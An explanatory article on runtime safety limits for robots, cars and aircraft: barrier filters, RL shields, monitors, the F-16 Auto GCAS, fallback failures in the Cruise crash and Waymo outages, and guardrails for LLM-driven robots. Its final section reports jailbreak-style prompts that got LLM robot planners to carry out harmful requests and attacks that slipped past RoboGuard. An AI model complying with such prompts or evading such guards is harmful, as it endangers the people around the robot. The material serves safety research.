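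The brakes restrict the choice of α. To slow down exactly along v = αd, the robot needs a deceleration of αv, which is 1.5 m/s² at full speed and within the 2 m/s² its brakes can provide. A car at 15 m/s with brakes that can provide 6 m/s² can use an α of at most 0.4 per second. It must then begin to slow 37.5 metres from the edge, twice its braking distance of 18.75 metres, even without allowing for reaction time. A designer can recover some of this space by including the braking distance in h, but this makes the condition more complicated.

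Mehmood and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty with this method, which is that the optimization problem may have no solution. Suppose one condition requires the robot to stay away from the kerb and another requires it to stay away from a wheelchair user who is approaching faster than it can reverse. No command satisfies both. The designer has to prove in advance that this never happens or give the filter a fallback action. In that situation, Black-box Simplex would still have its stored plan to follow.

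### Shields for machines that learn by trial and error

Early in reinforcement learning, a policy tries nearly every action, including ones that break the limit. In 2017 Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shielding, which filters the learner's actions both during and after training. Engineers write the limit in temporal logic and describe the machine and its surroundings as a finite number of states. Software calculates the safe set before training starts.

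For example, suppose a robot's distance from the road is a whole number of steps, with 0 meaning the road, and its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps per move. In each move, it can change its speed by one, then rolls towards the road at the new speed. The software starts with every state on the sidewalk and deletes those from which even braking puts the robot in the road at once. This removes speed 2 at distance 1, and speed 3 at distances 1 and 2. The software then deletes any state from which every action leads to a deleted state or the road. This removes speed 3 at distance 3, because even braking leads to speed 2 at distance 1. A further pass deletes nothing, so the remaining states are the safe set.

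The shield permits only actions that keep the robot in that set. At distance 4 and speed 2, the learner may brake or hold its speed but not accelerate, since accelerating would leave the robot at distance 1 with speed 3.

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the learner has chosen it. With replacement, the learner may associate the forbidden action with the harmless result of the substitute. Designers can add a penalty for choosing forbidden actions. Even so, a policy trained without encountering the consequences of those actions may depend on the shield, so removing the shield after training is risky.

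The computation the method requires also grows quickly. With 20 distances and four speeds, the robot has 80 states. Adding a pedestrian who could be in any of 100 places raises the number to 8,000, and three such pedestrians raise it to 80 million. Engineers therefore have to simplify the description, and the guarantee then applies to the simplified version. A robot that slides one step further than the description allows can leave the safe set even though the shield permitted each action.

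### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that if a monitor watches a program and can only halt it, the only rules it can enforce are safety properties, which forbid something from ever happening.

The argument relies only on the fact that a monitor cannot observe future events. A monitor halts a run based on the events so far, so it would also halt every other run that began with the same events. It can therefore enforce a limit only if every forbidden run contains a definite moment of violation, as it does under a safety property. The rule "the robot eventually returns from the road" has no such moment, so a monitor could never justifiably halt the robot for breaking it.

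A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can observe the relevant events and prevent the next one. Schneider was writing about computer security, where a halted program does nothing more, but a halted robot may still roll, and time still passes. "Be back on the sidewalk within 30 seconds" is a safety property, but halting the robot in the road after 29 seconds guarantees a violation. Enforcing this rule takes a backup controller that returns the robot to the sidewalk before the deadline. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce more rules than monitors that can only halt.

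A monitor can sometimes detect that a goal is out of reach before the machine fails to achieve it. Ferrando and colleagues modelled a rover that inspects five places in a simulated store of nuclear waste and must return to the entrance if radiation is too high. If the rover measures high radiation before it has visited all five places, every future the model allows ends in an aborted mission, so the monitor reports, before the rover aborts, that the full inspection is impossible. This gives an operator time to make another plan.

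Refusing a forbidden request before it takes effect is the simplest kind of enforcement. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, added a monitor for this to ROS 2, a widely used platform for robot software. In simulation, they tested it on a wheeled robot with an arm, whose driving and arm software ran independently. They wrote three rules:

- The robot may start driving only if the arm is in one of two compact positions.
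- The arm may not start a new movement while the robot is driving.
- The gripper may not start to open while the robot is driving.

Without the monitor, the robot obeyed a request to open its gripper two metres into a five-metre trip and dropped the box it was carrying. With the monitor, it refused the request and carried the box to its destination.

Even these rules leave a gap, because they check conditions only when a request arrives. Suppose the arm accepts a request to move while the robot is parked, and a request to drive arrives before the arm has visibly moved. The robot may drive because the arm is still in a compact position, and the arm may keep moving because its request came before the driving began. The robot then drives with its arm unfolding and breaks none of the three rules. A further rule against starting to drive while an arm movement is pending would close the gap.

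In a separate benchmark of very short computing tasks, the monitor made the tasks take 6.5 times as long at the median. That ratio would be much smaller for a longer task, such as driving across a room. In the simplest configuration, the monitor added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per task, during which a sidewalk robot travels about a centimetre. This monitor approved everything without evaluating any rules, so real rules could add to the delay.

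### The assumptions behind the guarantees

The guarantees from all these methods depend on the same few assumptions. The sidewalk robot that starts to brake 0.86 metres from the kerb shows what happens when one of these assumptions is false.

- **The motion model is right.** If wet leaves halve the deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot needs 1.43 metres and stops 56 centimetres past the kerb.
- **Disturbances stay within a bound.** The calculation can allow for a slope or a push up to some size. A harder shove from a passer-by falls outside it, and a designer who allows for very hard shoves gets a robot that keeps well away from every kerb.
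- **The sensing is correct.** If the kerb is 20 centimetres nearer than the software estimates, the robot ends up 20 centimetres over it.
- **The computation finishes in time.** A reaction time of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2 adds 45 centimetres.
- **A safe action is available.** A pedestrian who steps out ten metres ahead of a car at 15 m/s puts it outside the safe set at once, and no filter can bring it back by braking. Stopping is also not always safe, least of all for an aircraft.

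Designers can cover small errors with a larger margin, and they can check some assumptions during operation. The monitor from Ferrando and colleagues, for example, compares each event with its model of the rover and reports when the rover departs from the model, because the model's predictions no longer apply. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one does not stop the monitor. But a check may not reveal that the brakes are weak until the robot has to use them.

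### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The best-known deployed system of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which protects fighter pilots. A pilot who blacks out in a hard turn or loses track of which way is up can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory over nearly three decades, and it entered service in late 2014.

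The design resembles Simplex, with the pilot as the main controller, about which nothing has to be proved. According to Edwards AFB, the software continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a profile of the ground from stored elevation data. When the path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until it is clear of the terrain. Enforcing the limit, "do not hit the ground", requires an accurate position and an accurate map, but no camera-based recognition.

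Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch cited 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots when she announced that Israel would install the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives lower figures of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

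Counting saves takes some judgment, because the pilot might have recovered without help. In one case that Lockheed Martin describes, a student blacked out and the system began to roll the aircraft upright, but he then regained consciousness and pulled harder himself. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports on three incidents in the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves by the software, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one.

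The counts also leave out failures, so they do not give a success rate. But an unconscious pilot in a dive has few other ways to survive, so a dozen or so saves is strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will also begin installing the system on two of its jets.

### Staying out of the pilot's way

A collision avoidance system that took the controls during ordinary low flying would be dangerous in itself, and pilots would switch it off. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, list the principles behind such systems as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". It makes sense to put preventing collisions last, because the system can do so only if pilots leave it on.

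The main way to avoid nuisance activations is to wait until the last moment, and the hard pull makes that possible. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses roughly 210 metres of height before it levels out with a 5 g pull, compared with about 850 metres with a 2 g pull, not counting the height lost while rolling upright. A gentler system would have to act about four times as high above the ground and would interrupt much deliberate low flying.

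LeClair and colleagues advise that an automatic recovery use nearly the same force as a pilot would in a manual one. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system lets the pilot override it. Before it entered service, its developers flew a test aircraft low over desert and through the canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check for unwarranted activations (Wright-Patterson AFB, *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*).

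Light aircraft are a harder case because their autopilots generally stay below 2 g. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a NASA system for these aircraft. The system had a protection rate of 98.45% in more than 60,000 simulated situations. Many of the failures occurred near stall speed and in very mountainous terrain, where there may have been no safe action.

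The researchers then replayed recordings of more than 8,000 real flights by small Cessnas near Los Angeles. In 34.05% of them, the system would have activated at least once when it didn't need to, mostly around airports, where pilots fly towards the ground on purpose. The recordings lacked details such as the bank angle, which the researchers had to estimate, so some of these activations may come from errors in the estimates. LeClair and colleagues reported few unnecessary activations with a different version of the software, but their sample was only 53 flights, flown to test the system.

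Crashes are so rare that even a much better system would mostly intervene unnecessarily. The replayed flights lasted a little over 3,000 hours. LeClair and colleagues give a rate of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for light aviation, and Hook and colleagues estimate that such a system could prevent up to about a quarter of them. At those rates, the system would be expected to prevent less than 0.01 fatal accidents in the replayed hours, while about 2,700 flights had an unneeded activation. That is more than 300,000 interrupted flights for each fatal accident prevented. Suppressing activations near runways more effectively would remove most of the interruptions, but it would also remove the protection there unless the software could distinguish a landing from a crash.

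## What the machine does when the limit stops it

An F-16 that is about to hit the ground can nearly always roll upright and climb, so the designers of its collision avoidance system had an obvious action to substitute for the pilot's. For many other limits, there is no obvious substitute action. A sidewalk robot that must never enter the road can wait, turn back or try another street when its path is blocked. All three options obey the limit, so the designer has to choose among them on other grounds.

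Stopping is the usual choice, and it is a good one for a slow robot on a wide sidewalk, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. A car that stops on a rail crossing may be in the path of a train that needs a kilometre to brake. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may keep its own passengers safe, but it delays help for people in a burning building.

A driverless car's fallback should bring the car to what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". As Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the industry standard requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available. The definition also covers only crashes, so it leaves out the harm a stopped car does by being in the way.

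### Four fallbacks and what they cost

| Fallback | Suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Slow machines with space around them | Blocks whoever needs the space |
| Continue slowly | Doubts that more time or a closer look may settle | The machine keeps moving while its software may be wrong |
| Pull over | Roads with a clear edge | Needs more driving, perhaps just after something has gone wrong |
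| Ask a human | Rare, unfamiliar situations | Delay, reliance on a network, and wrong answers |

A designer can combine these fallbacks. A car might slow down, send a question to remote assistance, and pull over if no answer arrives within 30 seconds. But each step depends on its own condition, such as whether the kerb lane is clear, and the software can misjudge that condition like any other. The risk is higher than usual because a machine often needs its fallback when its sensing is already poor.

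Human help also varies in quality. A remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin. US Senator Markey (2026) investigated remote assistance and reported that companies' standards and qualifications for assistants differ widely.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes. Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their reports into a single timeline.

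The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's lane, and the Nissan's driver fled.

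| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph; software classifies a side impact |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | Car sets off again to pull over |
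| 3.8 | Left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | Software responds to the wheel slip and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | Car comes to rest |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. The fallback then made her injuries much worse. According to Carrier Management (2024), the car could have made an emergency stop in place after the impact, but it pulled over instead because the software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision. Pulling over after a side collision is sensible if it gets a damaged car out of traffic. Here, it required the software to correctly identify the type of collision and the pedestrian's location.

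The software was wrong about both. It had last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. The car's own body hid most of her from the lidar, and although a side camera showed her lower legs throughout, the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as a person's. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so pulling over would have achieved little even if nobody had been underneath.

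The car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A second fallback, meant for a car that can no longer control its movement accurately, stopped it sooner, although the software never recognised that a person was trapped.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which suggests that the fallback ran as its designers intended. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote assistance before moving. It stood still for a twentieth of a second before it started to pull over. Assistants connected within five seconds of the impact and could see from a slightly delayed video that the car had hit someone, but by then it was already moving again.

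A car that waits after every minor bump blocks a lane each time, and Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged designs that moved quickly out of the way. But a needless wait of half a minute only delays some traffic, while a needless movement can kill someone under the car. A reasonable design would include a separate limit, binding on the fallback, that prevents the car from moving after a collision until someone has confirmed that nobody is under it.

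### What Cruise told the regulators

Koopman's timeline also shows how differently Cruise informed the people who asked about the crash.

| Date in 2023 | Audience | What they learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | City transport, police and fire officials | Saw the full video and discussed it |
| 3 October | NHTSA, in a meeting | Did not see the full video there; nobody discussed the dragging |
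| 3 October | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Nothing, by the DMV's account |
| 3 October | News media | Saw a video that ended at the impact |
| 3 and 11 October | NHTSA, in required written reports | Nothing |
| 13–16 October | California DMV | Received the full video |
| 2 November | NHTSA, in the 30-day report | Full mention, with a recall of 950 vehicles |

Quinn Emanuel's report states that NHTSA received the full video on 3 October, outside the meeting. Connection problems disrupted some of the showings and kept regulators from seeing the car pull forward. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the report's finding that Cruise still "did not verbally point out these facts". By the time of these discussions, more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging.

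The law firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. That conclusion deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation and the firm did not interview DMV staff. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. It is also hard to blame a bad connection for the written omission, since the company's deputy general counsel and its communications director both approved a draft that left out the dragging.

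The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that its failure to disclose the dragging at the first meeting was one of the reasons cited in the order. The chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and the company cut its workforce by 24%.

The car's automatic recordings had a similar gap. The car sent remote assistance a three-second video of the collision and later a 14-second one, but neither included the pullover that followed. Designers should keep the car recording until the fallback, in this case the pullover, has finished.

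### One power cut and a fleet of waiting cars

Cruise's fallback failed in one car, but many of Waymo's cars had problems at the same time on 20 December 2025, during a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco.

The cars were already programmed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but they could also ask remote assistance to confirm that they should proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on already congested streets. Many stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), and Waymo suspended the service until Sunday evening.

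Waymo did not say how many cars stalled or for how long, so the 7,000 crossings do not yield a failure rate. A made-up example shows how the backlog could form. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars and each normally needs help once every five hours, which makes 100 requests an hour. Five assistants who take a minute over each request can answer 300 an hour, so hardly any car has to wait.

Now the power fails. Each moving car meets a dark signal every ten minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five of them, or 1.2 times an hour. If all 500 cars kept moving, they would send 600 requests an hour, twice what the assistants can answer. Cars that are waiting send no new requests, so the queue grows until the moving cars send only as many as the assistants can handle:

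moving cars × 1.2 = 300

Every car is following a cautious and sensible rule, but in the solution only 250 are moving. The other 250 are stopped in the street, and each waits 250/300 of an hour, or 50 minutes, for an answer that takes one minute to give.

Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but they don't all depend on the same five people for permission to proceed. If each of 500 cars had an independent 1% chance of being stuck at any moment, about five would be stuck on average, and the chance of finding more than 20 stuck at once would be less than one in a million. If a shared cause instead stopped the whole fleet 1% of the time, the average would still be five, but usually no cars would be stuck and occasionally all 500 would be.

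To fix this, Waymo gave the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This moved them, in the table of fallbacks, from asking a human towards continuing by themselves. Whether that makes junctions more dangerous depends on how often assistants had been correcting the cars, which Waymo did not report.

Adding assistants would also work. In the example, 12 could answer 720 requests an hour and keep the queue short, although most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. An early version of a California bill would have required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, or 167 for this fleet. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that such a ratio ignores how often cars request help. On the arithmetic alone, the objection is fair if a company plans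 for the rate of requests on its worst day.

Extra staff can't help if the cars can't contact them, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Answering the requests in order may not clear the street either. A Stanford CIS commentary observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a company may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each car separately. An earthquake could cause all these problems at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with one.

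The next mass stoppage, on 4 July 2026, had a different trigger. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026). TNW's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several of the cars that stalled in the city that night had run out of battery. Better information about power cuts would not have kept those cars running.

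Shared behaviour can also cause trouble when nothing else is wrong. In August 2026, Coco delivery robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk because several rerouted at once. A single robot on the new route would have been unremarkable. ABC7 reports that Coco apologised for the inconvenience, which seems to have been the only harm.

### Blocked emergency vehicles and the new rules

A stopped car does far more harm when it blocks an ambulance. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) cites an investigation that found at least six incidents up to March 2026 in which police or other responders had to take control of a Waymo car. In one, an officer was on the way to a mass shooting. In June another officer moved a Waymo car that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

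After these incidents, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July. It complained that the cars had missed flares and smoke, rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and noted that human drivers who obstruct responders can face fines and jail. It called the developers to meetings by the end of the month to present solutions.

The letter has little legal force of its own. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes it as a call to action that names no company and sets no performance standard. But NHTSA said it would continue to use its existing enforcement powers. On 30 July the agency opened a public docket for new guidance on subjects including emergency responders and remote assistance. The same package allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

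New regulations in Texas will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight for driverless fleets after robotaxis blocked emergency responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

A California statute, which FindLaw reproduces, lets emergency officials impose a limit directly by sending a company an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies a place by address, junction or coordinates. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official sets the initial duration and can extend it. Companies must also answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise a car or have it moved as responders direct.

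These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). A company whose car violates the zone can have its permit restricted or suspended (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

The method has an advantage over detecting emergencies by camera because it needs only the car's position and a map, as with a drone's geofence. The car can comply even if its software cannot recognise smoke or a fire hose. But the two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction, and a car in gridlock may take much longer to get out. Somebody also has to send the message while dealing with the emergency, and a network failure like the one in San Francisco could stop it from reaching the cars.

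A bill in Congress would create a similar federal power, with the same two minutes to comply and a maximum duration of 72 hours. California's SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, adds penalties for cars that remain in the way and takes effect in July 2028. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), companies will have to send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one. If a car blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after that request, the fine can reach $10,000.

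The law also requires companies to notify cities when an outage affects their cars. Legislators struggled to define such an outage. The June version covered anything that affected, or could affect, multiple vehicles running the same software. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned in *SB 1246* (2026) that this definition could include faults in only a few cars and overload officials with minor notices.

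### Are cautious stops an acceptable price?

Some people argued during the power cut that Waymo's cars were right to play safe. Human drivers behave erratically at dark junctions, and a stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over. Fortune describes the question as a choice between traffic flow and citizens' safety.

The defence is quite strong for short stops in ordinary conditions. If emergency vehicles use a street ten times a day, a car that stops there for two minutes will meet 10 × 2 / 1,440 of them on average, or one for every 72 stops. The emergency vehicle can often drive around the car. A stop with even a small chance of preventing a serious collision may well be worth the delay.

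During the 50-minute waits in the example, each stopped car would meet about 0.35 emergency vehicles, so 250 cars would have about 87 such encounters, compared with three or four if each had stopped for only two minutes. Even if only one encounter in ten causes a delay, almost nine emergency vehicles would be delayed. The true number could be higher, because a disaster that stops the cars may also increase the number of emergency calls. When waits are this long, people's safety depends on traffic flowing, so the two are no longer competing goals.

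Defending the stops also requires evidence that they prevent collisions. If a car at a dark signal waits for confirmation and then proceeds exactly as it had planned, the wait has achieved nothing. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. It decided to refine them after the power cut, which suggests that it no longer thought all of them were worth the delay.

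Human drivers obstruct ambulances too, so the fair comparison is between rates of obstruction. A human driver can usually move when a firefighter shouts, whereas responders had to move some of the Waymo cars themselves. California's new rules require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised, and from 2028 SB 1246 will add quarterly reports on response times. Those figures should be able to replace the invented numbers used here.

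## Limits for robots run by learned models

A driverless car has one job, so engineers can write a short list of fallbacks for it. People can ask some newer robots to do almost anything, such as clear a table, fetch a snack or hand over a knife. Nobody can list every way such tasks might go wrong, and the software that performs them contains no written rules about tables or knives.

These robots often have two learned parts. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner from Google DeepMind that watches video, talks to people and works out the steps of a task. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a humanoid robot is told that the watering can belongs in the green bin on the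 bottom shelf. It walks to the table, picks up the can, walks to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. Some researchers control a robot arm with general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 instead of using a specialised planner.

The code that runs such a network mostly multiplies and adds. Training adjusts a huge collection of stored numbers that shape what the robot does with a watering can, but no single number means "water" or "never". An engineer who wants the robot never to put a phone in water therefore has no line of code to inspect or edit for that rule.

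The filters that keep a machine inside a safe set do not prevent every harmful action. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEASH* that an arm can follow a collision-free path and still lower a phone into a bowl of water. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in one of their tests. A designer can try to train a rule against such actions into the model, state it in the model's instructions, or have something outside the model check what it proposes.

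### Training the rule in

The best argument for training is that it can cover cases nobody wrote down. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of Google DeepMind's benchmark for robots' common sense about safety. They used US hospital reports to produce 319 short scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely type of injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average, presumably without having been given rules for such specific cases.

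The models were worse at the judgments a robot needs in order to act. The top models scored 74% on whether a proposed action would reduce or increase the risk, and 66% on how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards. When the scenarios were videos instead of text, accuracy at recognising the risk fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. Smaller models, which are the easiest to run on the robot itself, generally did worse than large ones.

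More training helps. Jindal and colleagues trained models on examples in which written reasoning about a robot's physical limits came before the answer, and these models did better than all the leading general-purpose models in the comparison.

A trained-in limit is still only a tendency. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models control of a robot and four unsafe instructions. Four of the models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object "in the majority of trials", but not in all of them. Prompts written to get around a model's refusals can also weaken these tendencies. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, gave a planner built on GPT-4o harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit. It refused nearly 99% of them when they were worded plainly, but complied with up to 92.3% when the researchers used such prompts.

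### Stating the rule in the instructions

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that the designer puts at the start of the model's instructions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used models to write most of their constitutions. One model proposed a dangerous change to a photograph of a home or office, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator applied it to the photograph. The first model then wrote instructions that would be good, bad or harmless in the new scene, along with rules to prohibit the bad ones. The researchers assembled constitutions from these rules.

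"Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety" measured how often a model given a constitution, or written set of rules, agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. The best result was 84.3%, with a generated constitution, which beat both human-written constitutions and no constitution. An automatic process that amended the rules raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. The wording therefore matters a good deal, but even the best version disagreed with people on roughly one instruction in six. The test measured only judgment, since the model answered questions about instructions and did not have to carry them out.

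A short constitution such as "do what's best for humanity" leaves nearly everything to the model's training. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, prescriptive one held up better when the underlying model was hostile or compromised.

ASIMOV-2.0 also tests narrower rules. A robot's instructions might state that each arm can carry 10 kilograms and that the robot must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms. The model sees a picture and must point to the objects it may lift. In September 2025 the tested models broke the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often when the constraint concerned the gripper's shape or type.

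Newer models do much better on what appears to be a similar test. DeepMind published its July 2026 results as a chart, and Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives the figures:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

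Robots given the same written rule would have behaved very differently with the April model than with the July model. Whether a stated rule works therefore depends on training, and designers who rely on one have to test it again with every new model. Even at 97.9% accuracy, a robot that faced a thousand such decisions a day would get about 21 wrong if its work were as hard as the benchmark.

DeepMind has since added ASIMOV-Agentic, which is closer to real operation. According to Parada, it measures whether a planner refuses unsafe calls to the action model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when uncertain. The launch announcements include no scores for it.

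Google DeepMind's planner can stop a robot when someone comes close, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* calls this feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

### RoboGuard

Ravichandran and colleagues designed RoboGuard to keep working even when the planner is adversarial. It takes four steps to get from a rule written in words to a corrected plan.

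1. **Rules in words.** A designer writes general rules in advance. In the tests there were three: respect privacy, harm nobody and keep out of hazardous areas. The designer also lists the robot's commands, such as "go to" a place.
2. **A map of the scene.** While the robot works, mapping software maintains a graph of places and objects. Links show which places the robot can travel between and where it can reach each object.
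3. **Translation.** A language model separate from the planner applies each rule to the current map and writes the result in temporal logic. If the map shows a person in region 2 and the robot might hit them, "harm nobody" could become G ¬goto(region_2), meaning that the robot never goes to region 2. This model does not see the user's request, so a malicious user cannot argue with it directly.
4. **Correction.** Ordinary software writes the planner's proposal in the same notation and checks it against all the formulas. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. If it fails, the software discards it and returns the safety formulas as the specification to follow.

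Ravichandran and colleagues say that the outcome stays as close to the user's wishes as safety permits, but the algorithm in their paper can only accept the whole plan or replace it.

They tested 70 harmful requests in three types of simulated environment:

| Type of request | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Disguised with a standard template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
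| Tailored to defeat the planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Tailored with full knowledge of the guard | Not applicable | 5.2% |

In a set of 35 harmful behaviours on a real wheeled robot, tailored requests succeeded every time without the guard and never with it. The guard blocked none of the safe tasks in either setting.

The researchers also prove that step 4 always gives a safe plan, whatever the planner proposes. "Safe" here means that the plan obeys the formulas a language model wrote in step 3. The failures in the table came from missing or wrong formulas, for example when the model had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of simulations, 4.3% of the attacks succeeded. This rose to 12.8% when the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing its formulas, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random, although the proof was equally valid in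 all three cases.

Replacing the model can do similar damage. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) repeated the 70-request benchmark with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in place of GPT-4o. RoboGuard let 10% of the attacks through, while a simpler baseline that judges a single plan let through 2.86%. RuleGraph, the paper's graph-based method, stopped all of the attacks and completed all 40 safe instructions in a separate test. RoboGuard's formal step evidently doesn't make up for a weaker translation.

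The map is the other weak point. In one physical test, the robot was asked to find a person and run into them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard generated a formula that kept the robot away. If the software had missed the person, the robot could have hit them without breaking any formula.

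### Checks that continue during the task

A plan can pass its check and become dangerous later, for instance if a cat jumps into a laundry basket just before the robot drops a dumbbell into it. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a "runtime governance layer" between the learned agent and the packaged skills that move the robot. Before a skill starts, the layer checks whether the robot may use it in this setting and whether the action complies with policy. It then monitors the robot's data as the skill runs, and can interrupt the skill, return the robot to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person.

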